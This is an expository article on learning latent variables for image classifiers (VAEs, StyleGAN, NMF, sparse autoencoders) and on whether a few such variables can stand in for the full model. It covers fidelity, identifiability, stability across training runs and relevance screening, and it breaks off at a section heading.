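# Learned latent variables as features in image classifiers, and whether a few of them can stand in for the full model

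## Image classifiers, latent variables and what it means to stand in for a model

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as landbird and waterbird, or healthy leaf and diseased leaf. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which turn pixels into scores using millions of numerical weights learned in training. Researchers who want to know what such a network responds to often try to describe it with far fewer quantities, called latent variables, in the hope that each one tracks a single visual property such as colour, shape or background. If a few latent variables are enough to predict the network's output, researchers may want them to stand in for the network, whether to explain its decisions, to audit it or to run in its place. People use "stand in for" to mean different things, and whether the substitution is justified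 depends on which meaning they intend.

### The classifier as two steps

Write the classifier as a function f that takes an image x and returns a list of class scores. A neural classifier splits into two parts, f(x) = g(h(x)). The part h turns the image into a representation, a list of numbers that no longer correspond to single pixels. The part g, the prediction head, turns that list into class scores. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, h can be everything up to the last layer. It then yields 2,048 numbers per image, and g is a single linear layer. With z = h(x), the score for class k is

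f_k(x) = w_k · z + b_k,

a weighted sum of the entries of z, with one set of weights w_k for each class, plus a constant b_k. The highest score wins.

The network's structure doesn't determine where to cut it. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, cut a ResNet-50 just before its final layer and one stage earlier, but other layers would also work. A late cut leaves a simple head, g, because most of the computation happens before it, while an early cut leaves much of the computation in g.

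The two parts sometimes come from different sources. Vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from images paired with text, often provide a ready-made h. Developers freeze the image encoder and train only a lightweight head on top. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes this practice as widespread.

### What a latent variable is, and why anyone wants one

A latent variable is a quantity that a learning procedure computes from an image or from a classifier's activations (the values of its units for that image). Pixels and labels are not latent variables.

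A pixel is raw input that gives the colour of one spot in the image. A neuron is part of the network, and its activation is one of the numbers a layer outputs. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the same distinction, treating pixels as input features and neurons as model components. A latent variable may correspond to a single neuron or to a weighted mix of many. It may also come from a separate network, such as an autoencoder, that learned from the images and has no connection to the classifier.

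Unlike latent variables, concepts such as "striped" and "has wheels" come from people and have meaning without a network. Kůr and colleagues define a concept as a function from images to numbers between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). Whether a given latent variable follows such a function has to be tested, because a variable named "yellowing" may respond to yellow leaves, evening light or both.

The older way to explain a classifier is a heat map, or saliency map, which colours each region of an image by how much it matters to the score. Habaragamuwa, Oishi and Tanaka (2021), in *Achieving Explainability for Plant Disease Classification with Disentangled Variational Autoencoders*, point out that if a diseased leaf is yellow and wrinkled in the same place, the map highlights that place but doesn't show which property mattered. It also can't show degrees of yellowing, or properties of the whole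 image, such as resolution, which have no location. Their system classifies leaves from latent variables, then redraws a leaf while changing one variable so that a person can see what that variable controls.

Heat maps can mislead people even when the rival properties sit in different places. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Been Kim and colleagues used pictures of objects with a caption printed along the bottom, and they knew roughly whether each network relied on the object or on the caption. People who saw the heat maps picked the more important of the two 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The experiment is old, and it measured what people read off the maps, which may be less than the maps contain, though the maps are meant for people to read.

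### Relevant to the label, or relevant to the model

Keeping only a few latent variables requires ranking them by relevance, either to the true label (how much they differ between waterbirds and landbirds, for example) or to the model's own output (how much they change its scores). It's easy to confuse the two because a good classifier's outputs mostly agree with the labels, but the rankings differ when a model relies on the background.

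The standard case is Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) lists 3,498 training images of landbirds on land, 1,057 of waterbirds on water, and only 240 of birds on a mismatched background. The background alone therefore gives the right label for 95% of the training images.

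Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on images of this kind. It classified 73.8% of images correctly in the least accurate of the four combinations of bird and background. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%. It had therefore learned to tell the birds apart nearly as well as a network that never saw a misleading background, and its errors came largely from how much weight the head gave to the background.

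Retraining only the head, g, and leaving h unchanged repairs much of the damage. In Roder and Schweighofer's recent runs, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 90.7%, while overall accuracy rose only from 93.6% to 94.3%. However, it requires retraining on images that break the pattern. Without any, the network with the retrained head scored 15.1% in its worst group, compared with 33.4% for ordinary training.

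In a simplified example, let b be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let s be +1 for a water background and −1 for land. Suppose the head computes b + 2s and answers "waterbird" when the sum is positive. Adding the two is plausible, because Kirichenko and colleagues report that class scores on Waterbirds are close to the score for the bird plus the score for the background. Suppose also that the backgrounds are shuffled so that each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. Screening against the label then keeps b, which matches the label on every image, and discards s, which matches it on half of them. Screening against the model's answers keeps s and discards b, because the answer always follows the background. Keeping only b is the right choice for identifying birds, but a description of the model that includes only b misses its main flaw, which is its reliance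 on the background.

Classifiers rely on irrelevant cues in ordinary photographs as well as in artificial datasets like Waterbirds. *UNBOX* (2026), which presents a method for auditing classifiers without access to their internals, reports a "daisy" class that depends more on the surrounding vegetation than on the form of the flower. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang (2025) removed pieces of ImageNet photographs one at a time and found, across several models, classes in which the predictions for many images depended heavily on things like watermarks.

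The same choice arises outside vision. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, fitted a linear model to health-survey records of 25,535 people. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index, to predict death within five years. They then divided the credit for each prediction among the variables using two versions of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain. The version that preserves correlations in the data gave body mass index some of the credit because it varies with inputs the model used, while the version that breaks those correlations by intervening on the inputs gave it none.

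Chen and colleagues don't call either answer wrong. A loan applicant who has been refused needs to know about the bank's model, while a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares about the biology and uses the model only as a means of studying it. That seems right, but anyone who proposes to replace a model with a few variables is making a claim about the model. Sometimes only the data-side answer is available, as in the settings that *ExplainerPFN* (2026) deals with, where nobody can query the model with altered inputs.

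It is hard to check whether a method has found what a model uses, because the right answer is usually unknown. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built cases where it is known. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe the set-up as images of objects placed in scenes, with one network trained to name the object and another to name the scene. A sound method should rate the object as more important to the first network than to the second.

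### Four claims in one phrase

A set of variables is sufficient for an output if one can produce the output from that set alone. A set is necessary for a behaviour if the model loses the behaviour without it. Ablation means replacing a variable's value with zero, an average or its value from another image to see what changes.

Sufficiency is a property of a whole set of variables, and each member can look useless on its own. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs whether the number of heads in m independent coin flips is odd. All m flips together determine the output, but given any m − 1 of them, odd and even are still equally likely. Conversely, if two variables carry the same information, either may be sufficient and neither is necessary.

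Now take the sentence "these five variables can stand in for the model". It can mean any of the following:

1. The five variables predict the true label as well as the model does.
2. They reproduce the model's outputs, mistakes included.
3. Changing them changes the outputs in the way that the full model's outputs would change.
4. They are what the model computes with.

Each claim is stronger than the one before it and needs its own evidence. The ordering strictly holds only for exact matches, since a reduced model that agrees with the original on 95% of images can still differ from it in accuracy by up to five percentage points. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the general case for separate evidence in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, writing about language models. They sort evidence by the rungs of a ladder from causal inference: what goes together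 with what, what happens under an intervention, and what would have happened on one particular input under a different intervention. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. Predicting labels and reproducing outputs both belong on the lowest rung, however accurately a model does either.

Equal accuracy is the easiest thing to show, since it takes only a labelled test set, but it is weak evidence that two models agree. On the Waterbirds training images, a reduced model that uses only b gets every label right, while the b + 2s head gets 95%. The two disagree on all 240 exceptions, and on half of the images when backgrounds are shuffled. To show that the variables reproduce the model, one has to compare the reduced model's outputs with the original's on the same images. The degree to which they match is called fidelity.

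A reduced model can agree with the full model on ordinary images but respond differently when an image is changed. Yeh and colleagues imagine a classifier that uses only an animal's colour, and a dataset with equal numbers of cats and dogs in which 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black. A reduced model that uses only the species will agree with the classifier on 90% of the pictures. Changing a white cat into a white dog changes the reduced model's answer but not the classifier's. In this dataset, the black cats and white dogs already reveal the difference. If every cat were white and every dog black, the two models would agree on every picture, and telling them apart would require changing a picture in this way or finding an animal that breaks the pattern.

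Success under such changes does not establish the last claim, because two sorting programs can return the same list for every possible input using different steps. The claim that a model computes with certain variables is about the model's steps, so it has to be tested inside the network and specify a layer.

Wang and Lu (2026) show in *Inference Dynamics* how much the layer matters. They paired each image with a matched copy that lacked some visual cue, such as the background, and kept only pairs in which removing the cue lowered the score of the predicted class. They ran both images through the same network. Then, one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's original location with those from the cue-free run and measured what share of the cue's effect on the score disappeared. They preferred this to setting the activations to zero because the replacements come from the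 same network processing the same scene. Early in the network, the replacement removed most of the effect. In 86 to 93% of the pairs, depending on the dataset and the type of network, it removed little after a certain depth, typically around 60% of the way through. The cue still influenced the decision after that point, but no longer through its original location. A variable read from that location in a late layer could therefore still carry information about the background without being how the background affects the score.

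## How the latent variables are learned

Latent variables can be learned from the images alone, in which case they describe how the images vary. This method also provides a way to draw the variables, but they may leave out what the classifier relies on. Learning them from the classifier's activations instead gives variables that describe how its internal representation varies, but finding out what they stand for takes further work. With either source, a second training run on the same data can produce a different set of variables.

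### The variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns a few latent variables, often about ten, from unlabelled images. It consists of two networks. The encoder takes an image x and outputs a mean and a variance for each latent variable, which together describe a bell curve of plausible values. The decoder takes one value drawn from each curve and turns those values back into an image. Training adjusts both networks to make the following quantity, averaged over all images, as large as possible:

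E[log p(x | v)] − KL(q(v | x) ‖ p(v)).

Here v = (v_1, …, v_m) are the latent variables, q(v | x) is the encoder's distribution for the image x, and p(v) is a fixed distribution called the prior, usually a separate standard bell curve for each variable. The first term is high when the decoder reconstructs the image well. The second term is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior and is zero only when the two are identical. An encoder that returned the prior for every image would incur no penalty, but it would give the decoder no information about the image. Training therefore leads the variables to carry information about the image only if the gain in reconstruction outweighs the penalty.

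A variant called the β-VAE multiplies the penalty by a number β greater than 1. Its developers wanted a disentangled representation, which has no agreed definition but roughly means that changing one underlying property of the image changes only one latent variable. The β-VAE often came closer to this than the plain VAE, and Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, worked out why. Let q(v) be the distribution of the latent variables over the whole dataset, and q(v_j) the distribution of one of them. The logarithm inside the penalty then splits into three:

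log [q(v | x) / p(v)] = log [q(v | x) / q(v)] + log [q(v) / ∏ q(v_j)] + log [∏ q(v_j) / p(v)].

Averaged over the images, each piece has its own meaning:

- The index-code mutual information measures how much the latent variables reveal about which training image they came from.
- The total correlation measures how far the variables are from being statistically independent of one another. For two bell-shaped variables with correlation r it equals −½ ln(1 − r²), which is 0 when r = 0 and 0.83 when r = 0.9.
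- The dimension-wise KL divergence measures how far each variable, taken alone, strays from its prior.

Raising β increases the weight on all three terms, including the mutual information, so a large β removes information about the image from the variables. Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE raises only the weight on total correlation. Computing q(v) exactly requires every image in the dataset, so they estimate it from small batches. The estimate is biased, but it needs no extra network.

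They tested the method on drawings of simple shapes and on synthetic faces, where they knew the true factors, such as rotation and lighting. For each factor, they measured how much information each latent variable carried about it, subtracted the second-highest value from the highest, and scaled the difference to lie between 0 and 1. They called this score the mutual information gap. Measured this way, the β-TCVAE offered a better trade-off than the β-VAE between disentanglement and fit to the images. Removing the mutual-information penalty made no significant difference, and *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) still calls that term's role in disentangling controversial. Habaragamuwa and colleagues use the same split in their plant-disease classifier.

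Independence is only a proxy for what people want from the variables, and in some datasets it is a poor one. In the Waterbirds training images, the background matches the bird 95% of the time. A VAE with one variable for the bird and one for the background would therefore have a high total correlation. The background variable could be replaced with one that records whether the background matches the bird. The new pair would hold exactly the same information and, if the match rate is the same for waterbirds and landbirds, would be independent, so it would have a lower penalty. But someone who wanted to find and remove the classifier's use of the background would have no single variable to remove.

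The total-correlation penalty applies to values drawn from the encoder's bell curves, but a classifier built on a trained VAE usually takes the means of those curves as input. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) found that as they strengthened the penalty, the total correlation generally fell for the drawn values and rose for the means. The exception was a method that penalises correlation between the means directly.

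### StyleGAN's style coordinates

VAEs train stably but often generate blurry images, as *Review of Disentanglement Approaches for Medical Applications* (2022) notes. The blur is a serious drawback if a person has to judge what a variable controls. A generative adversarial network (GAN) usually produces sharper images. It trains a generator to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones.

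StyleGAN, a GAN that Nvidia researchers introduced in 2018, has latent variables at several depths. A small network first turns a random vector into an intermediate vector. At each layer of the generator, a learned linear map then converts the intermediate vector into one number per channel, called a style coordinate, which sets how strongly that channel contributes to the picture. Style coordinates in early layers mostly affect coarse properties such as pose, while those in late layers affect colour and fine texture. Changing only one coordinate can alter a single property, such as the shape of an eyebrow, but the training objective doesn't guarantee this.

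StyleGAN has thousands of style coordinates, so there are far more variables to screen than in a ten-variable VAE. A plain StyleGAN also has no encoder, so to describe an existing photograph, someone must train one or search for the coordinates that reproduce the photograph. Any error in that step carries over into the explanation.

### Factorising the classifier's activations

The other approach starts from z = h(x), the representation inside the classifier. It collects z for n images as the rows of a matrix Z and approximates Z as a product of two matrices, Z ≈ VD. Each row of D is a direction in activation space. The entries of V are the latent variables, and each row of V lists how much of each direction one image contains. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that several popular methods minimise the same squared error, ‖Z − VD‖², under different restrictions.

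Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the directions to be at right angles. Its variables can be negative, so one direction can partly cancel a large contribution from another. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in either matrix, so it can only build a representation by adding parts together. This tends to make the parts easier to interpret.

Kůr and colleagues describe how one method, ICE, applies NMF to a classifier. Just before a ResNet-50 averages over image locations, it represents each image as a 7 × 7 grid of locations with 2,048 non-negative numbers at each. ICE collects these grids for many images of one class, stacks all the locations as rows, and fits a chosen number of directions. For a new image, it produces a small map for each direction, showing where and how strongly that direction is present. Because the rest of the network only averages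 and takes a weighted sum, multiplying a direction by the class weights gives its weight in the class score.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) allows many more directions than the representation has dimensions but uses only a few of them for any one image. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, train one on an image classifier's activations. In the notation used here, the encoder, decoder and loss are

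v = ReLU(W_enc (z − b_dec) + b_enc),

ẑ = W_dec v + b_dec,

loss = ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σ_j |v_j|.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a variable is either off or positive. The columns of W_dec are the directions, ẑ is the reconstructed representation, and the loss is an average over the training images. A larger λ turns more variables off and makes the reconstruction worse.

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) explains that dividing a variable by ten and multiplying its decoder column by ten shrinks the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Developers prevent this by fixing the length of each column or by including that length in the penalty. Another variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest variables for each input.

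SAEs use so many directions because of the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. This can work because few of the properties are present at once. Fel and colleagues typically use five directions per dimension, which gives 10,240 latent variables for ResNet-50. De Santis and colleagues use at most four because they pay for a language model to label every variable. They also discard variables that rarely or never switch on. They set the cut-off by feeding the SAE's reconstruction back into the classifier and removing rare variables only as long as the classifier's performance drops by no more than about 1%.

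### What each source leaves out

The standard VAE objective does not involve the classifier. It favours whatever helps reconstruct the image, and large areas of colour affect it more than small details. Kang found that some ImageNet classifiers depend heavily on watermarks in certain classes. A watermark covers few pixels, so a VAE with ten variables can leave it out with little increase in reconstruction error, and screening those ten variables cannot then recover it. StylEx, a later system, addresses this by including the classifier in the generator's training.

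The difficulty with an SAE is seeing what a variable represents, because the decoder produces activations and not pixels. People have to infer the meaning from the images that activate the variable most, or from heat maps of where it is active. De Santis and colleagues show a language model ten images that strongly activate a variable and ten that don't, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ask it for a short name. Because they treat that name as a hypothesis, they have the language model label images for each concept and train new predictors on those labels, rather than using the SAE's variables directly as named concepts.

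An SAE can also miss what matters to the classifier, because it is trained to reconstruct the representation, while the prediction head may depend on a direction in which the representation hardly varies. Fel and colleagues measured how closely the directions in a dictionary match those the head uses. They compared each ImageNet class's weight vector with the most similar direction in the dictionary, scoring a perfect match as 1. TopK SAEs on a ResNet averaged between 0.23 and 0.33, depending on dictionary size. On ConvNeXt, another image classifier, the average stayed at 0.17 even as the dictionary grew from 512 to 32,000 directions.

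Those numbers are low but hard to interpret. If the head recognises a zebra by adding up "stripes" and "horse-shaped", a dictionary with one direction for each would match the zebra weights only moderately well, yet it would be more useful than one that matched them closely. A better test is whether a classifier still works when it uses the SAE's variables.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, training linear classifiers on the final representation of three vision networks and then on the SAE variables computed from it. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 83.8% for DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled images, and from 79.7% to 81.9% for CLIP. Accuracy fell from 80.1% to 78.3% for a ResNet trained on ImageNet itself. On paintings, cartoons and other artistic renditions of the same classes,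 accuracy was lower with the SAE variables for all three networks, falling from 75.2% to 66.3% for DINOv2. They lacked the resources to tune the linear classifiers further, so the small gains may not hold after more tuning. In the ResNet result, which is the most relevant to replacing a classifier, the SAE lost some information about the class before any variables were discarded.

Individual variables can be very specific. In a late layer of DINOv2, Olson and colleagues found that 90 of about 12,000 variables each responded to exactly the ImageNet classes in one broader category, such as whales or woodwind instruments. Fel and colleagues found one variable that responds to the shadows of dogs and another that responds to barbers but not to their customers.

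### Why the data alone do not settle the variables

Suppose that yellowing and wrinkling vary independently across a set of leaves, each following a standard bell curve. A generative model could have one latent variable for each. It could also have

u_1 = (yellowing + wrinkling)/√2 and u_2 = (yellowing − wrinkling)/√2.

These two variables are also independent and follow the same bell curves. A decoder that receives them can undo the mixing and draw the same leaves. The two models therefore generate the same images equally often, so we can't tell from unlabelled images, however many we have, which model has the right variables. This is a problem of identifiability, meaning whether the data determine the variables.

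Locatello and colleagues proved that any two or more independent latent variables whose joint distribution has a probability density can be mixed in infinitely many ways that keep that distribution the same but make every new variable depend on every old one. A method trained only on images therefore can't distinguish the original variables from the mixtures without assumptions about the model and the data, or some form of supervision. The theorem covers arbitrary data, so real images may still have some structure that makes the original variables easier to identify.

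"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" reports on a test of six VAE-type methods, each trained with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on seven datasets, for a total of more than 12,000 models. A seed sets the random numbers that training starts from and ideally makes no difference. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest was due to the seed, which often made a model with a bad setting score higher than one with a good setting.

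Choosing a setting that had scored well on another dataset helped little. When Locatello and colleagues did this, the resulting model did at least as well as a randomly chosen one in 59% of trials. Scores that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, didn't reliably identify the good runs either. The experiments used simple rendered objects and methods from 2018 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for a modern model trained on photographs. The longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different disentanglement scores sometimes rank representations differently.

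Solving this problem requires further assumptions. Locatello and colleagues point to three sources of extra information: the order of frames in a video, knowledge that certain images share a property, and interaction with the scene. For example, if two photographs show the same leaf in different light, a method can require that only the variable for light changes between them. The mixtures u_1 and u_2 would fail a similar test with two leaves that are equally yellow but differently wrinkled, because both mixtures would change.

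SAEs depend on a different assumption, sparsity. A leaf with some yellowing and no wrinkling has only one active variable in the original variables, but two in the mixtures. If most properties are absent from most images, a method that prefers few active variables can rule out the mixtures. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove a formal version of this in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every representation is an exact sum of at most K directions from a fixed list, called a dictionary, that the directions are distinct enough, and that the inputs include varied examples of every combination of K directions. Then no other dictionary can describe the representations exactly with fewer directions active at a time, and a smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many active at a time.

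Whether a real network meets these conditions is an empirical question. Peng and colleagues tested the theory on models that represent text, and an image classifier's activations may not be exact sums of this kind. Even if they were, training would still have to find the unique solution. Training an SAE twice and comparing the results is one way to check both at once.

### How far two training runs agree

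The variables in an SAE come in no particular order, so comparing two SAEs requires matching their variables. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, pair each variable in one SAE with a variable in the other so that the average similarity of the pairs is as high as possible. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. They count a variable as shared if it gets the same partner whether they match by encoder or decoder directions, and both similarities are at least 0.7.

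These results come from language models. Two SAEs trained on the same layer of the small model Pythia 160M, with the same data in the same order but different seeds, shared 42% of their roughly 32,000 variables. SAEs with 131,000 variables trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the variables in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched variables had a clear meaning, so a single run misses meaningful variables that another run would find. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. SAEs with the ReLU penalty shown above overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

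Fel and colleagues trained several kinds of dictionary, each with 2,000 directions, on the vision model DINOv2. They ran each method four times and paired the directions in the same way, but reported the average similarity instead of the share above a threshold. The middle column gives the share of the variation in the activations that each method reproduces.

| Method | Variation reproduced | Average similarity between runs |
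|---|---|---|
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 |
| SAE with ReLU and penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 0.54 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |

The two forms of NMF agree well from run to run but reconstruct the activations poorly, while ordinary SAEs reconstruct them well but agree poorly between runs. An average similarity of about 0.5 could mean that half the pairs match perfectly and half not at all, or that every pair matches halfway. It therefore can't show that half of the concepts survive a change of seed, which is how Fel and colleagues interpret it as a first approximation. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting an average similarity together with the share of pairs above 0.7 and the stricter count of shared variables.

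Results from language models show how much the choice of measure matters. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens (pieces of text). For one type of SAE on the model Gemma-2-2B, training on 5 million tokens gave an average similarity to the reference of 0.45, not far below the 0.54 for TopK on DINOv2, but only 2.2% of the variables passed Paulo and Belrose's test. With 50 million tokens, 28.9% passed. The study varied the amount of data, not the seed. Still, reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, so good reconstruction does not mean that the dictionary has stopped changing.

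The last row of the table is Fel and colleagues' own method, which seems to combine the strengths of the others. It builds every direction as a weighted average of cluster centres computed from the data, plus a small correction. Brzozowski and Chung dispute the stability figure. They attribute it to a shared starting point and cite a separate study of their own as evidence. Fel and colleagues' published code outline makes the objection plausible. It starts each direction at one of the cluster centres, in order, so runs that use the same centres start from the same dictionary. Agreement between such runs is weak evidence that the data determine the variables.

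The method did have some success where the right answer was known. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects drawn from a set of 9 to 20, ran them through DINOv2, and checked whether some variable could signal each object's presence. The relaxed archetypal SAE was right 94% of the time, compared with 81% for TopK and 80% for PCA. The lower scores are weaker than they look because, with 20 objects to choose from, each object is missing from 80% of the collages, so a variable that never switches on would score 80%.

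The disagreement between runs may matter less than it appears from the counts. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that, in language models, the variables that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The other variables have little effect individually, but as a group they lie in the same low-dimensional part of the activation space in every run. Each run divides that part up differently. This resembles the mixing of yellowing and wrinkling, where the members of the pair can vary while the pair as a whole stays fixed.

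Peng and colleagues also report more agreement than the seed comparisons suggest. In their text models, about 70% of the variables in an SAE with 4,000 directions had a match in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,000 directions. This is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's finding that small SAEs overlap more than large ones. A small SAE has room only for the most common properties, which different runs seem to have in common.

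A linear prediction head that uses all the variables in a shared subspace can produce the same scores from either run's version. But the choice of run matters when someone keeps only five variables, or presents those five as the properties the classifier uses. Repeating the training directly tests which variables recur. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers a method that takes less computation, combining six statistics from a single run to predict which variables will recur. Given one variable that recurs and one that doesn't, the method ranks them correctly about 87% of the time.

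## Screening variables by their association with the class

A trained VAE may have ten latent variables and an SAE many thousands, so anyone who wants to keep five has to choose. The easiest way is to run a set of images through the encoder, record the value of each variable v_j next to the class of each image, and keep the variables most closely associated with the class. This requires no changes to the images or the network. The class can be the true label or the classifier's own prediction. The formulas are the same for both, but the variables kept may differ, as in the Waterbirds example.

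### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much the value of a variable reduces uncertainty about the class, on average:

I(V_j; Y) = Σ_y ∫ p(v, y) log₂ [p(v, y) / (p(v) p(y))] dv.

Mutual information, measured in bits, is zero only if the variable and the class are independent, and it can't exceed 1 when there are two equally common classes. Suppose landbirds and waterbirds are equally common and the background matches the bird in 95% of images. A variable that identifies the bird then carries 1 bit about the class, and one that identifies the background carries 0.71 bits. Shuffling the backgrounds across images would reduce the background variable's value to zero.

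Mutual information detects relationships of any shape, including those where a variable is extreme in either direction for one class and moderate for the other. Rescaling a variable doesn't change its mutual information with the class, so variables in different units can be compared directly.

The mutual information between a latent variable and the class is hard to estimate from a limited number of images. The simplest method sorts the variable's values into bins and counts how often each bin occurs with each class, but chance unevenness in the counts inflates the estimate. With B bins, C classes and n images, a variable unrelated to the class gets an average estimate of roughly (B − 1)(C − 1)/(2n) nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. For 20 bins, 10 classes and 1,000 images, that comes to 0.12 bits. The true value for a variable weakly related to the class can easily be lower than this,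 so the estimates need to be corrected or compared with estimates from shuffled labels.

### Relevance alone and relevance given the other variables

A variable is marginally relevant if it carries information about the class on its own. It is conditionally relevant if it carries information about the class that the other variables don't. The conditional mutual information, I(V_j; Y | V_−j), measures conditional relevance, where V_−j stands for all the variables except V_j. In the Waterbirds example, the background has a marginal relevance of 0.71 bits and a conditional relevance of zero, because another variable identifies the bird and so determines the label.

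A variable can also be useful in combination with another even if it has no association with the class on its own. Suppose half the leaves in a set are diseased, which makes them yellower, and half the photographs, chosen independently of disease, were taken in warm light, which makes any leaf look yellower. Let d be +1 for a diseased leaf and −1 for a healthy one, let l be +1 for warm light and −1 for cool light, and let the measured colour be c = d + l. Colour alone provides half a bit of information about disease, since it determines d when c is +2 or −2 but gives no information about d when c is 0. Light alone provides no information about disease, but colour and light together always determine it, because d = c − l. A screen that ranks variables by marginal relevance would discard the light variable and lose half of the available information.

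Ranking variables by conditional relevance gives two exact copies a score of zero, however informative they are, because neither adds any information to the other. Discarding every variable with a score of zero would therefore remove both copies. To avoid this, we have to remove variables one at a time and recalculate the scores after each removal.

Forward selection works in the other direction, starting with an empty set. It first adds the variable that gives the highest accuracy alone, then repeatedly adds whichever remaining variable most improves accuracy when combined with those already chosen. It skips variables that duplicate ones already in the set, and in the leaf example it would pick colour and then light. It can miss two variables that are useless individually but informative together, such as two coin flips when the class is whether they match.

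In *Variational Autoencoder Kernel Interpretation and Selection for Classification*, Mendonça, Mostafa and colleagues (2022) compared forward selection with a ranking that takes less computation. They trained a VAE with 16 latent variables on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, froze the encoder, and trained a classifier on its output. The classifier's weights were probability distributions, so repeated runs on one image showed the uncertainty of its prediction. With all 16 variables it reached 97% accuracy. Forward selection needed 136 tests of the classifier (16 + 15 + … + 1) to order the variables.

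The ranking that needs less computation doesn't use the classifier. For each digit, it measures the KL divergence between one variable's distribution and each other variable's, then averages over the other variables and the digits. Variables that differ most from the rest rank highest. Checking this order took only 16 tests. The two methods agreed on the seven least relevant variables and put them in almost the same order. Adding the last five variables changed accuracy by only about 1%.

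That agreement is surprising, because the KL ranking never compares one digit with another. A variable that stayed near 3 for every image while the others stayed near 0 would rank first and carry no information about the digit. Similar distributions don't make variables redundant either, since two fair coins have the same distribution and neither predicts the other. The ranking probably worked because the VAE's penalty tends to make the encoder return the prior for variables the decoder doesn't need, so their distributions look alike. There is less reason to trust the ranking among variables that do carry information, and the two methods ordered the top nine differently.

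### Differences between class averages

A simpler screen asks whether a variable's average differs between classes. The F test compares the spread of the class averages with the spread of values inside each class:

F_j = [Σ_c n_c (m_jc − m_j)² / (C − 1)] / [Σ_c Σ_(i in c) (v_ij − m_jc)² / (n − C)].

Here v_ij is the value of variable j for image i, m_jc is its average over the n_c images of class c, and m_j is its average over all n images. If the variable's true average is the same in every class, F tends to be close to 1. The test converts F into a p-value, the probability of an F at least this large when the true class averages are equal.

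Dividing by the spread within the classes makes F independent of units, unlike the raw difference between averages. But F only measures differences between averages. A variable that is near zero for healthy leaves and either strongly positive or strongly negative for diseased ones can have the same average in both groups and an F near 1.

A variable can have a tiny p-value and still be of little use for classification. With 10,000 images in each of two classes, a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between the class means gives a p-value of about 0.0004. If the variable is normally distributed in each class, the best threshold on it would classify only 51% of the images correctly.

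Hotelling's T² extends the comparison to several variables at once. For two classes,

T² = [n_1 n_2 / (n_1 + n_2)] dᵀ S⁻¹ d,

where d lists the differences between the class averages and S is the covariance matrix inside the classes, which records how the variables vary together. In the leaf example, light has the same average for both groups and would fail an F test. For colour and light together, T² has no upper limit, because colour minus light doesn't vary at all inside a class.

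Hu and Sejdinovic, in *Robust Deep Interpretable Features for Binary Image Classification*, use a statistic of this kind during training instead of afterwards. They add it to a VAE's objective so that the encoder learns to place the two classes far apart, and then select variables with a sparse linear classifier. This makes selection easier, but because the labels have shaped the variables, the variables no longer show which differences between the classes would have been prominent if the encoder had learned from the images alone.

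### Class selectivity of SAE variables

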